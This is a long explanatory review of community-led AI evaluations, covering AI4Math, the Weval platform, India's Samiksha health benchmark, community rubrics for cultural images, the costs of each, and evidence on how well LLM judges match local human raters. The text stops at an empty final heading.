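# Can community-led AI evaluations scale, and do they improve models? The open research questions

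## What is a community-led AI evaluation, and what is it supposed to achieve?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Most evaluations come from developers (the companies or groups that train and release models), universities or specialist testing bodies. In a community-led evaluation, people outside the developer decide what to test and what counts as a good answer. They are usually users or local experts, such as students, medical professionals or civil-society organisations (non-profit groups that work with a community). Supporters claim that people can make and repeat these tests in large numbers, and that developers will use the findings to make models more capable and safer.

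### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each a single question or task, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same benchmark to several models to compare them. When an item has one right answer, a program can check the model's answer against a key. Requests for advice or explanation have no such key, so the test's maker writes a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the patient to see a doctor within a day". A person or an LLM judge then scores each answer against the rubric. An LLM judge is a second language model that receives the question, the answer and the criteria and returns a score.

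A harness is the software that sends items to a model, then records and scores the answers. Building one used to take a programmer. With Simon Willison's *smevals* (2026), a tool for small evaluations, a user can tell a coding agent to read the instructions and build the test as a folder of plain-text files.

Developers are better placed than anyone else to test their own models. They can test a model while it is still in training, change it the same week, and keep the results private. An outsider usually gets only the finished product and whatever the developer chose to publish about it. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that tries to bring public input into AI development, complains in *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* that this published material is hard to use. The documents that accompany new models list hundreds of evaluations without a standard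 record of prompts and settings, and small changes in either can change a score substantially. Developers also release benchmarks for general use. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a multilingual mathematics benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It may be a good test, but the Qwen team also trains models.

### Who decides

An evaluation is community-led if people outside the developer decide which items it includes and which answers count as good, regardless of who writes the software or pays for the computing. The case for giving them these decisions is that people who live in the social context where an AI system is used can see outcomes that a tester elsewhere would not think to look for. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, a perspective in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, starts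 from the observation that AI systems often adapt to several layers of social context, which then shape their outcomes.

Paid labelling resembles community-led evaluation in that ordinary people read model answers and rate them, but labellers apply criteria that the client wrote. The distinction is less clear when the workers also write the questions, as they do for pay in Samiksha, an Indian programme that appears in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025).

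Public voting meets half of the definition, because voters choose the questions but don't have to say what makes an answer better. A visitor types a question, reads two models' answers and picks the better one. A vote for a friendlier tone therefore counts as much as a vote for a correct dosage. LLM Arena collects votes mainly in English, and the French government has built compar:IA to gather preferences mostly in French, according to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*.

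Professional auditors do state their criteria, but they choose them as experts or on a client's behalf. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are the most prominent. Its Singaporean counterpart has published advice on identifying relevant risks, building realistic test environments and combining rule-based, LLM-based and human scoring. The distinction between professional audits and community-led evaluations is also not sharp. The Collective Intelligence Project describes contributions to its platform as audits, and it helped set up a forum that writes minimum operating standards for independent evaluators.

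Deliberation is harder to classify. Agnew, the project's research director, describes using structured public discussions as the ground truth for model evaluations. In one such exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives decided what would count as political bias in an AI system. The exercise produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with agreement above 70% across the political groups. The participants decided what counted as good, but the organisers had picked the subject. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on public attempts to make AI systems misbehave, distinguishes instrumental feedback from deliberative feedback. One way to read the difference is that people giving instrumental feedback supply material for a test whose purpose someone else has settled, while people giving deliberative feedback can argue about the purpose itself. Both are called participation, but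 only deliberative feedback gives participants much control over the evaluation.

The word "community" is also used for evaluations in which the community makes neither decision. In Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), anyone can submit a model's results on an existing benchmark to a public leaderboard. This lets more people run the tests but doesn't change what the tests contain.

### AI4Math, a complete small evaluation

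A group of Latin American students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, built AI4Math during a mentorship programme on AI governance and technical safety. They wrote 105 university-level mathematics problems in Spanish, covering algebra, calculus, geometry, logic, combinatorics, number theory and probability. Each problem had to be original and have a single, clearly defined answer. The students wrote step-by-step solutions and reviewed one another's work. They also tested the problems on OpenAI's GPT-4 and reworked or dropped those that were trivial or badly posed.

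They then gave the set to six models, some proprietary and some open, in Spanish and in English, with and without a prompt to reason step by step in each language. One answer per problem in each of these four conditions makes 105 × 4 × 6 = 2,520 answers, which a student group can manage.

The team reports that performance varied across models and subjects, most of all in geometry and probability, and that comparing languages exposed inconsistencies that a test in one language would have missed. It declines to rank the models or draw general conclusions about them, which is reasonable given the small number of problems. For a model that gets half of 105 problems right, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. If the problems were split equally among the seven subjects, each would have 15, and the margin within a subject would be about 25 points. (Two models that answer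 the same problems can be compared somewhat more precisely.) Using trial runs on GPT-4 to remove problems it found trivial also biases the set, making it harder for GPT-4 and closely related models than for others.

The students claim that the procedure matters more than the scores. A trained team built an evaluation from scratch with public tools and little money, and they see no reason why others couldn't do the same for science, policy or languages with few benchmarks. They call the method scalable and are preparing a larger version, but one pilot shows only that it can be done once.

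Translating English benchmarks is a cheaper way to get Spanish items. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) uses four English reasoning benchmarks that another group had translated into ten other languages, including Spanish, with GPT-4o. Qwen3-32B compared each translation with its English source for meaning, mathematical consistency, solvability and fluency. One of the four benchmarks has 500 problems, nearly five times as many as AI4Math. Translation can produce far more items, but it cannot supply a different choice of problems, because every item comes from an English-language benchmark.

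That choice may not matter much in mathematics. AI4Math argues that items written in Spanish carry reasoning structures and teaching traditions that English tests leave out, but an integral has the same answer in either language. AI4Math changes who chooses the items but barely addresses the other half of the definition, which is what counts as good. That half matters when the right answer depends on where the user lives and what the user needs.

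### Weval and the argument for it

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* argues for community-led evaluation using two imagined users. A doctor in Mumbai describes a well-nourished middle-aged patient with joint pain, fatigue and some hair loss. The chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections from poor sanitation, where the doctor would think first of autoimmune disease. A teacher in rural Montana asks for a biology lesson, and the chatbot suggests field trips to museums that are hours away. Both users recognise the mistake at once, but neither can get a correction into the model's training. The developer, in San Francisco, cannot test for every clinic and classroom. The project therefore proposes to give such people the tools to write their own tests, and to pool the results. Its free and open platform, Weval, is meant for this purpose.

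The project sorts evaluations into tests of capability (reasoning, coding, mathematics), tests of risk (misuse, attempts to get round safeguards) and tests of context, and it considers only the last kind underdeveloped. In its best example, it worked with Factum, a Sri Lankan partner, and grassroots groups before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections to ask models practical civic questions. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied the local context. This supports the claim that such failures exist and that local groups can find them, but it does not show that a developer's staff would have missed them. To test that, researchers could have practitioners and laboratory staff write questions on the same subject and count the failures each set uncovers.

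A test contributed to Weval is a plain-text file called a blueprint. According to Weval's guide for contributors, the file contains prompts and, under each one, a list of what a good answer should do. A prompt can be a single question or a whole conversation. In the guide's beginner example, the prompt concerns a politician accused of corruption without definitive proof, and the criteria include reporting the allegations without presenting them as fact. A criterion can be an ordinary sentence, which LLM judges assess, or an exact check that software performs, such as whether the answer contains a certain phrase or stays under 200 words. Contributors can also give some criteria more weight than others, add an ideal answer for comparison, and choose which models to test.

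By default two judges, Qwen3-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, score each plain-language criterion on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and the platform combines their verdicts. The score for the required criteria is then a weighted average:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where s is the score on a criterion and w its weight. An author can also write alternative routes to a good answer, say "answers directly" or "asks a sensible clarifying question". The platform averages each route separately and keeps only the best, P. If a prompt has both kinds of criteria, its score is (R + P) / 2. The guide works through a case in which three required criteria score 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, so that R is 0.75, while the better of two alternative routes scores 0.10. The result is 0.425.

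Another passage in the same guide describes the best route as one more point to average with the required ones. By that rule, the same answer would get (1.0 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.10) / 4, or about 0.59. A doctor or teacher who reads the guide could reasonably expect either number. The scoring is known to confuse people, and the guide includes a long list of reasons why a score may come out lower than expected.

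To publish a test, the author proposes the file through GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Weval's maintainers review it. According to Weval's software documentation, a scheduled program then automatically looks for new or outdated blueprints, runs them and posts the results on a public dashboard. A developer may update a model without saying what changed, and a rerun can show that its answers on, say, maternal health have got worse. AI4Math is a single set of results and has no such reruns.

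The guide also tells contributors to ground each criterion in an authoritative source, ideally by collecting verbatim passages from governments, central banks, legislatures or official rights organisations and writing the criteria from those. This rule protects the library from tests that merely record someone's opinion, but it conflicts with the argument for the platform, because the Mumbai doctor's advantage was supposed to be experience that nobody had written down. The more closely contributors follow the rule, the less their tests depend on their being local. For example, a test of the official rules for Brazil's instant payment system fits the recommended method perfectly, but a developer's own staff could in principle have written it from the same documents.

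People and AI models can also share authorship of an evaluation. Weval's home page, *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations*, credits the Sri Lankan test's prompts to Factum and its rubrics to Gemini Deep Research, a Google product. By a strict reading of the definition, this test is half community-led, because a local organisation chose the questions but a developer's model drafted the criteria for a good answer. The Collective Intelligence Project used another Gemini model to break human-written answers into criteria for a test on ambiguous questions.

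In March 2026, the project's home page did not give a total number of tests. It described 28 by name, on subjects from the Geneva Conventions to farming advice for Indian smallholders, and listed ten categories, the largest with 26 tests. Adding up the categories would not give a total, since one test can belong to several. By June 2026 the public store of blueprints had 505 recorded edits, which measure activity rather than the number of tests. The project writes of aggregating "hundreds worldwide", but the published figures do not show that the library has reached that size.

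The platform, Weval, still seems to be active. In August 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project listed it among its current work, aiming to do for evaluation what Wikipedia did for knowledge. On 21 October the organization published a guest essay about a public benchmark on Women, Peace and Security, the international agenda on women's part in preventing and ending conflict. Five days later it published an account of a free-expression evaluation with input from 2,200 people in three countries. Outside groups also run tests on the platform. *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*, in Tech Policy Press, describes a benchmark on that agenda that its makers tested through Weval. Widely available models rarely recommended consulting the affected communities before acting, and a separate study of conflict advice had found the same weakness.

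### From local knowledge to a changed model

Several steps have to happen before a test like that does any good, and the two claims made for community-led evaluation depend on different steps.

| Link | What has to happen | Which claim depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge to test | People who know of a failure turn it into items and criteria | Scale |
| Test to score | A harness runs the items, and people or LLM judges apply the criteria | Scale |
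| Score to trusted result | Others accept the score as correct, current and comparable | Scale and effect |
| Trusted result to developer's attention | The finding reaches someone who can act on it | Effect |
| Attention to changed model | The developer alters training, safeguards or a release decision | Effect |
| Changed model to benefit | People in the community get better help in ordinary use | Effect |

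Both claims depend on people still trusting the results when there are many more tests. A careful reader can check one test of 105 problems by hand, but nobody will do that for thousands of tests written by strangers. A developer who doubts the scores has a good excuse to ignore them.

The Collective Intelligence Project argues that scale also makes evaluations more likely to change models. A developer can dismiss a single doctor's test as an edge case, but not the same gap across hundreds of tests. Concern for its reputation and competition for users, who move to models that score better, would then push the developer to improve. Our Secure Future, an organisation that promotes a Women, Peace and Security benchmark, similarly expects that when a published test shows where models fall short, designers who want credibility in the market will respond. Both accounts assume that buyers notice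 such scores and care about them. A hospital choosing a system might, but it is less obvious that many people choosing a chatbot would.

Some supporters of community-led testing think it can succeed even if developers never hear about the results. *Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn't responsible*, from CNTR, a centre for technological responsibility at Brown University, concedes that tests designed by domain experts might not scale or generalise, but argues that they show exactly where a model helps, where it fails and whether a community should use one at all. A clinic that reads the results, for example, can pick a different model or do without. Governments can also use results when they buy systems. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that its evaluations have given India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka independent assessments for oversight and procurement.

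The project also reports that in 2025 its evaluations influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning. If so, at least the first five links in the chain have already held. But the report doesn't name any model or describe any change, so outsiders can't check the claim.

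## What does it take to build an evaluation with a community?

The first step in that process, turning local knowledge into items and criteria, is best documented in India. Karya (which pays low-income Indians for digital work), Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project run the Samiksha programme there. Between June and August 2025, they ran a pilot on health advice from chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot in enough detail that another group could copy most of the steps and estimate the cost of some.

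### Five organisations and 810 questions

The team started with civil-society organisations rather than patients because the Collective Intelligence Project reasoned that such groups know both the community and the subject, and have their own reasons to want a say in how AI develops. Five Indian health organisations agreed to take part. Four already had their own chatbots, so their staff had some idea of what people type into one. In each interview, one researcher asked questions and another took notes. The questions covered what people want to know about their health, where they go for answers now, and what would make a chatbot's reply useful or misleading.

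The researchers first hoped that the organisations would supply sample questions with ideal answers. Staff were willing, but they had time for only a few hour-long sessions over the whole project, all unpaid. The researchers switched to open conversation, which gave them more to sort afterwards but also brought up things they hadn't planned to ask about. One organisation explained that its own chatbot had never caught on because health workers would rather ask a colleague or search the web.

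The researchers drew 15 recurring topics from the notes and merged them into eight themes, such as maternal health, chronic conditions and care of older relatives, plus a catch-all. They wrote sample questions in Indian English for each theme, such as whether a person with low blood pressure can fast for Shivratri, a Hindu festival.

The organisations warned that their impressions were no substitute for hearing from users, so Karya recruited 15 native speakers, five for each language, who wrote 810 questions. In one, a woman who had her first child by Caesarean says her relatives think it is time for a second. She would like a normal delivery and asks what could go wrong. Another person asks whether to believe the older women at home, who recommend breastfeeding straight after birth, or the hospital doctors, who prevent it.

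The writers needed a lot of help. Their earlier work for Karya had been recording, transcribing and translating speech, and an open-ended writing task confused them at first. Coordinators ran training sessions, tutored people individually and sent back questions that read like a textbook. The sample questions also helped, but they influenced what the writers asked about, and one about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. People who make up questions at leisure also tend to write calm ones, so the set has few of the urgent problems that people bring to a chatbot.

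Real questions might have corrected this. The same workers took 260 English questions from the logs of a working chatbot and translated them into each language, adding cultural context, for 780 in total. The team left all 780 out of the evaluation. Many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone, or named medicines and government schemes that didn't apply in another state. One asked how to take "the shadow pill", probably a literal translation of Chhaya, an Indian contraceptive. The pilot therefore tested models only on questions that people had written for it.

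The 15 writers were between 19 and 36 years old, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. That makes them good judges of whether a chatbot writes natural Malayalam, but they may not represent the poor, rural or elderly patients whom many of these organisations serve.

### A rubric without an answer key

Hamna and colleagues chose not to write reference answers. Reliable ones would take a lot of doctors' time, even for a few hundred questions. They also argue that many of the questions have no single right answer, and that an official answer key would bring back the institutional point of view the project was meant to get away from. This second argument fits a question about cooking for a household where everyone eats differently, but not another question in the set, about whether wearing jeans at night makes women less fertile.

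Raters scored answers from three models on four criteria instead of checking them against an answer key. They judged whether each answer was clear and fluent, was helpful and relevant, seemed accurate, and was complete without being long-winded. For each criterion, they chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and recorded a spoken explanation. They also read answers in pairs and picked the one they preferred.

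The criteria came from the interviews but left out much of what the organisations said. The organisations wanted a chatbot to ask for missing details before giving advice, to reassure without prescribing, and to take into account that a patient's family often has a say. But each test was a single question and answer, and non-experts had to score it, so the researchers reduced these wishes to four general qualities that would suit a health chatbot anywhere. They also had to smooth over disagreements. One organisation liked a reassuring, slightly optimistic reply that sent the person to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

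Raters later reported that accuracy was hard to judge, even as a general impression. They had no answer key or doctor to consult, so they could easily give a high score to an answer that was fluent but wrong. Most of the pilot's local knowledge is in its questions rather than in its scoring.

### What the pilot cost

Karya paid Rs. 10 for each question written or localised and Rs. 20 for each answer rated. Writing the 810 questions cost Rs. 8,100, which was less than $100 in mid-2025. Localising the 780 questions that the team didn't use cost Rs. 7,800. Each model has to answer all 810 questions, so rating every answer once costs Rs. 16,200 per model, twice the cost of writing the test.

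For Q questions, m models and k ratings per answer, the workers' pay for writing and rating is

10Q + 20Qkm rupees.

The first term, the cost of writing questions, is paid once, while the second, the cost of rating answers, grows with every model. The pilot had 23 raters, 12 of whom had also written questions, but Hamna and colleagues do not state how many people rated each answer. At the minimum of one rating per answer, evaluating three models would cost Rs. 56,700, a seventh of it for writing. With two ratings per answer and ten models, writing would be about 2% of the total.

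The cost of comparing answers in pairs rises faster as models are added. If each comparison also pays Rs. 20, each pair of models adds Rs. 16,200. Three models make three pairs and ten models make 45, so comparing all ten would cost Rs. 729,000.

| Cost | Amount in the pilot | When it comes up again |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, themes and rubric | No published figure; organisations unpaid | With each new subject |
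| Recruiting and training writers | No published figure | With each new language or group of writers |
| Writing 810 questions | Rs. 8,100 | When questions go out of date |
| Rating one model's answers once | Rs. 16,200 | With every new model |
| Comparing two models' answers once | Rs. 16,200, if the same rate applies | With every new model, for each rival |
| Coordinating and checking the work | No published figure | In every round |

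The rows without figures probably account for most of the cost. They include salaries for the researchers who conducted and analysed the interviews, and for the coordinators who tutored writers and checked their work. If one coordinator earned Rs. 30,000 a month (an assumed figure), three months would cost Rs. 90,000, more than all the writing and one full round of ratings for the three models. The project also needed computing, and the five organisations donated their time.

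Some of this work can be reused as an evaluation grows. Training material for Hindi writers will serve the next hundred of them, and one set of interviews can support many more questions. Rating has to be repeated for each new model, because somebody has to read its answers. A community could pay for its questions with a small grant, but keeping human scores current as developers release new models takes a permanent budget.

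### From three languages to eleven

The partners followed the pilot with a much larger round and presented results in December 2025, but their accounts of its size differ. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and six domains, with over 100,000 human ratings. Microsoft Research gives more than 20,000 queries and 100,000 ratings. *Samiksha*, the technical report by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, gives 23,785 queries, about 150,000 human assessments and only four domains (health, law, education and finance). Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) also gives four domains. The technical report's figures are probably the ones to use, because it lists the themes in each domain and the number of queries.

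An earlier project with Karya's workers, *Pariksha* (2024), had already collected ratings on this scale, with 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in 10 Indian languages. Samiksha added consultation with civil society, and that part grew the least. The number of questions rose 29-fold while the number of organisations rose from five to 14, so the ratio went from 162 questions per organisation in the pilot to 1,700 in the expansion. The organisations were again unpaid, although the pilot's team had planned to find a way to pay them as the work grew.

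Bhat and colleagues also changed the rubric. Raters now ticked specific faults, such as missing details or a bad choice of words. They also said whether they would trust the reply and whether it showed an understanding of their local context, instead of judging its accuracy as before. Only the question on local context still required a spoken explanation, because recording four explanations had taken too long. People can answer a question about trust more easily than one about medical accuracy, but a persuasive wrong answer will do well on it.

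Local raters caught problems that a general rubric would miss. Some models answered Bengali questions as if the user lived in Bangladesh. When asked about paying an electricity bill online, one suggested Bangladeshi payment services that are no use in Kolkata. The guess was understandable because the prompts hadn't mentioned a country. The team plans separate tests for such cases.

There were too many questions for people to rate every answer. People rated 14 models, and rating each answer once would have taken 14 × 23,785 = 332,990 ratings and cost about Rs. 6.7 million at the pilot's rates. The team collected standalone ratings for 31,898 samples, just under a tenth of that number. Five models had about 4,000 each and the others about 1,000 each. Spread evenly over 11 languages and four domains, 1,000 ratings come to about 23 for each combination, too few to tell whether a model gives worse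 legal advice in Assamese than in Tamil. LLM judges scored every model on the full set of questions, and their ranking differed a good deal from the human one.

The most specific criticism came from the smallest part of the project, online workshops where Bhat and colleagues asked 11 experts from six organisations to discuss a few questions and answers in groups of two or three. The health experts objected to replies that suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor urgently, because a frightened person may try the remedy and put off the visit. In the education workshop, an organisation from Nagaland, a state in the far north-east, pointed out that models recommend digital and AI courses to young people who mostly hope to train in beauty and spa work in a bigger city. The finance experts found that answers assumed the user had a bank account, though many of the women they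 work with borrow informally.

Any of these could become a criterion in a rubric, but the raters' form had no place to record the first, and raters could record the other two at most by ticking "partial understanding of my local context". In Samiksha, a few hours of conversation therefore produced insights that 150,000 form-based assessments were not designed to collect. The team admits that the conversations were limited too, because they took place mainly in English and concerned English answers.

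The published evidence suggests that attempts to repeat the process abroad have not got far. In January 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project wrote that Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka had expressed keen interest. It reported that a small version run in Sri Lanka had found major gaps in models' knowledge, but it reported no evaluation in Brazil or Uganda. If the Sri Lankan version was the election test with Factum, it hardly counts as a repetition, because Sri Lanka held its local elections in May 2025, before the Indian pilot.

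A partner elsewhere would also need an organisation like Karya, which had signed up more than 134,000 workers by January 2026 and could already train and pay them. Karya has begun to offer its platform to others, with projects in Kenya and Ethiopia and pilots in South Africa and Bangladesh. These projects are for data work in general, and they may solve the problem of recruiting and paying people in a new country, but somebody there still has to do the interviews.

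### Rubrics for canes, drums and boats

Another team tried to put the community's knowledge into the scoring. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked what makes an AI-generated picture of a culturally important object acceptable to people from that culture. They worked with 10 blind or partially sighted people in the United Kingdom, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The British group discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, a device for writing and reading notes by touch. The Tamil group discussed a board game (Pallanguzhi) and a drum (the Mridangam), and the Kerala group discussed the white-and-gold Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

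In hour-long online workshops, a facilitator showed or described 10 to 16 pictures of each object, some generated and some real photographs. Participants said whether each picture could represent the object to the general public, and why. Then they listed what a good picture must get right. The researchers turned their answers into 48 yes-or-no criteria for the six objects, and counted a picture as appropriate only if it met every criterion for its object.

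Participants judged the objects as people who use them. A guide cane had to work as a cane and not look like a wooden walking stick, which mostly sighted people use. The Mridangam needed its leather straps, because players tune the drum with them. Some criteria reflected participants' wishes rather than facts about the objects. Braille notetakers come with either a braille or an ordinary keyboard, but the blind participants preferred pictures with braille keys, partly because they want more public money for accessible technology. An expert could not have inferred this preference from the devices alone.

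For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the saree was close to the community's. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display with visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person, and its rubric for the drum left out the black disc on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. How much the community added therefore depended on how well GPT-4o could already describe the object.

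The team then applied the community rubrics to 300 new images from five image generators. When the researchers scored the images themselves, 40% of the guide canes passed, as did between 8% and 18% of the notetakers, board games, drums and sarees. None of the boats passed. An AI judge that used the same rubrics agreed with the researchers on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object. But most of the images failed, so a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researchers more often on four of the six objects.

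Some evidence suggests that the rubrics captured what participants thought. The rubrics' verdicts matched the majority's on more than 80% of the workshop images. But the researchers had built the rubrics from those same judgments, and they note that new images and new judgments would have made a better test. They also dropped any criterion on which participants disagreed, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape. Participants disagreed on a third of the workshop images, so this step left out a good deal of opinion.

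Developers of general-purpose models would have to deal with thousands of communities, and Johnson and colleagues say their method is not feasible at that scale. Finding staff would be harder than paying participants. The 27 participants received £75 each in Britain and Rs. 500 each in India, for totals of £750 and Rs. 8,500. But the researchers picked these three communities because members of the team belonged to them, and the facilitator of the Indian workshops came from the same state as the participants. Working with a thousand communities would require a thousand people with such ties, and weeks of analysis for each handful of objects.

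### How much depth can lighter participation keep?

Johnson and colleagues suggest several ways to save time. Participants could send their views in writing over several days instead of meeting. Researchers could start from themes from earlier studies. Or a language model could draft the rubric and the community could correct it, with workshops only where the draft is badly wrong. They leave open how much depth these methods would preserve.

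The last suggestion takes the fewest resources, but there are reasons to doubt it. People reading a draft will notice an absurd criterion, such as a visual display for blind users, but they are less likely to notice something missing, and the machine-written rubrics often left things out. Drafts also steer people, as the sample question about snakebite did. In a live workshop, a confident speaker or a facilitator with firm views can steer the group too. Nobody has yet compared draft review with live workshops in the same community and on the same subject.

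If a community made one rubric in a workshop and another on the same subject with lighter participation, what share of the bad answers caught by the first would the second also catch, and how many hours would the lighter process save? Counting the criteria in each rubric would not answer this, because a long rubric can be full of trivia.

To compare ways of building a rubric with a community, researchers could recruit 144 people from Kannada-speaking families in one district who might use a chatbot for advice on pregnancy. They would divide them at random into 24 groups of six. Eight groups would meet for two live workshops with a local facilitator. Another eight would send voice messages over a week and comment on one another's points. The last eight would spend half an hour correcting a rubric drafted by a language model. Every group would see the same sample questions and answers and produce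 one rubric. Having eight groups per method matters because a single good rubric might only reflect a talented facilitator or one well-informed participant. Eight uncorrected machine drafts would serve as the baseline.

Trained raters would apply all 32 rubrics to the same 200 new answers, without being told which method produced which rubric. Using human raters keeps an AI judge's errors out of the comparison. At Samiksha's rate, the 6,400 ratings would cost Rs. 128,000, or about $1,500. A separate panel of local residents, midwives and doctors, who had no part in writing the rubrics, would mark the answers they would not want a relative to receive and explain why.

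Let W be the share of those bad answers that the workshop rubrics catch, L the share for a lighter method, and B the share for the uncorrected drafts. The researchers would set the pass marks so that every method wrongly rejects the same proportion of good answers, since otherwise a rubric that failed everything would win. The depth that the lighter method keeps is then

(L − B) / (W − B).

If workshops catch 80% of the bad answers, corrected drafts 74% and uncorrected drafts 50%, the corrected drafts keep 24 of the 30 percentage points that workshops add, or four-fifths. Most organisers would accept that result for a small fraction of the staff time. If workshops catch hardly more bad answers than uncorrected drafts do, this ratio means little, and the community's time would be better spent on writing questions or on another subject.

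With eight groups per method, the study could detect only large differences, and one district cannot represent thousands of communities. The saree and notetaker examples suggest the result will depend on how much models already know, so the study should run at least twice, once on a subject that models handle well and once on one they handle badly. It should also record who agrees to come back when the next model appears. Johnson and colleagues believe live meetings win people's commitment, and a method that saves hours in the first round could lose those savings if organizers have to recruit a new group for each later round.

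## Can AI judges stand in for community raters?

In Samiksha, human rating was the cost that recurred with each new model, and in the expanded round people rated only about a tenth of the answers. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) also attributes the spread of LLM judges to the limits of human rating, which is slow and expensive when tests have to run continuously, and hard to reproduce because raters disagree. If an LLM judge gave the same scores local people would, a community could test each new model for little more than the cost of computing.

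### How a judge applies a rubric

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) prompted an AI judge to rate each answer on the four criteria from Samiksha's pilot. For each criterion, the judge replies "yes" (2 points), "somewhat" (1) or "no" (0), then adds up the points. It has to assess the answer in the language it was written in, explain its assessment in English, and return everything in a fixed format that a program can read.

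A judge can also read two answers and pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that made LLM judges popular, points out that single scores can miss small differences between two answers. In its tests, which were all in English, GPT-4 matched human judgments more than 80% of the time, but it tended to favour longer answers and its own, and the order of the two answers affected its choice.

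### GPT-4o and Sarvam-M in the pilot

In 2025, Hamna and colleagues compared two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, with Samiksha's raters. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, was also one of the three models being tested. Newer models have since replaced both judges, so these results show what AI judges could do at the time.

Both AI judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks. People gave lower scores, and relative to the average score, their ratings varied about four times as much as the judges' ratings.

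The judges also disagreed with people about which answers were better. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other. The two judges correlated with each other at about 0.40 and with the human raters at about 0.13. Agreement with the raters was lowest on helpfulness (0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M, which is indistinguishable from zero) and highest on accuracy (0.16 and 0.11). This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because they may sometimes have been right on accuracy, which the raters had found hard to assess.

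Despite this, people and judges broadly agreed on the order of the three models when they scored answers one at a time. Qwen3 came first, Sarvam-M was close behind and Llama 3.1 was last. This is possible because each model's average covers 810 answers, and averaging that many answers shrinks random errors by a factor of about 28. A judge that is almost useless on a single answer can therefore still detect that one model is worse overall.

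But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The rankings also stopped matching when the judges compared answers in pairs. People preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o more often picked Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M, as a judge, gave Qwen3 the highest win rate, so it didn't just favor its own answers. Averaging reduces random errors but not a judge's consistent preference for one style of answer, which may be why the human and machine rankings diverged in the expanded round.

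### Forty-two judges on two benchmarks

Mukherjee and colleagues checked whether other judges do better. They tested 15 unmodified models and 27 variants that they had trained or prompted differently. Fourteen of the 15 judged Samiksha's health answers, and five judged 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages from *Pariksha*, the earlier project with Karya's workers. Three people had independently rated each *Pariksha* answer, so the researchers could measure how well the raters agreed with one another. They couldn't do the same for Samiksha because its published ratings don't identify the raters.

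| Criterion in *Pariksha* | Person with person | Judge with judge | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented facts | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Doing what the task required | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On language and invented facts, AI judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. These figures show that judges can agree because they share preferences or blind spots, so agreement among several judges, which many evaluators treat as a sign of reliable scores, is not enough to establish reliability. In some of the health answers that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, for instance, judges rewarded medical completeness, while people cared more about affordable care and a reassuring answer.

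AI judges did much better on the last criterion, which was whether an answer met requirements that a reader could verify. Their agreement with people was 88% of the agreement between two people. The answers, judges and raters were the same for all three criteria, so the difference must come from what they were asked to assess.

On Samiksha, AI judges correlated with people at only 0.09 on average, and with each other at 0.18. GPT-5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4o, correlated with people at 0.12. This suggests that old judges were not the only reason for the pilot's poor result.

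Combining judges helps more than the paper's pessimistic conclusion suggests. On language quality, the average score of all five judges correlated at about 0.38 with the average of two raters, compared with about 0.43 for a third rater. On invented facts, the correlations were 0.41 for the judges and 0.44 for the third rater, and on the verifiable criterion they were 0.63 and 0.55. (These are conversions from angles, the measure used in the paper.) Mukherjee and colleagues rightly stress that even an unlimited number of such judges would fall short of one person on the two subjective criteria, but the shortfall is small, and five judges cost far less than a person. The comparison does favour the AI judges, because it sets an average of five against an individual. On Samiksha, however, even the best statistical combination of all the judges predicted essentially none of the variation in human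 scores.

Tuning the judges helped a little. The researchers trained three open models that handle Indian languages on human ratings of answers to other questions. Training widened the spread of the judges' scores from about a third of the human spread to slightly more than the human spread, but their average correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. It had taught the judges to use the whole scale but not much about which answers people liked. It also made them worse at judging completeness.

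The best result, 0.184, came from a trained version of Sarvam-M that also saw examples of human-rated answers in its prompt. Stretching or shifting a judge's scores to match human ones never worked as well. A community with a small budget would probably do better to collect good examples than to add more judges, but the evidence for combining training with examples comes from only one model.

### Why refusals are easier to judge than helpfulness

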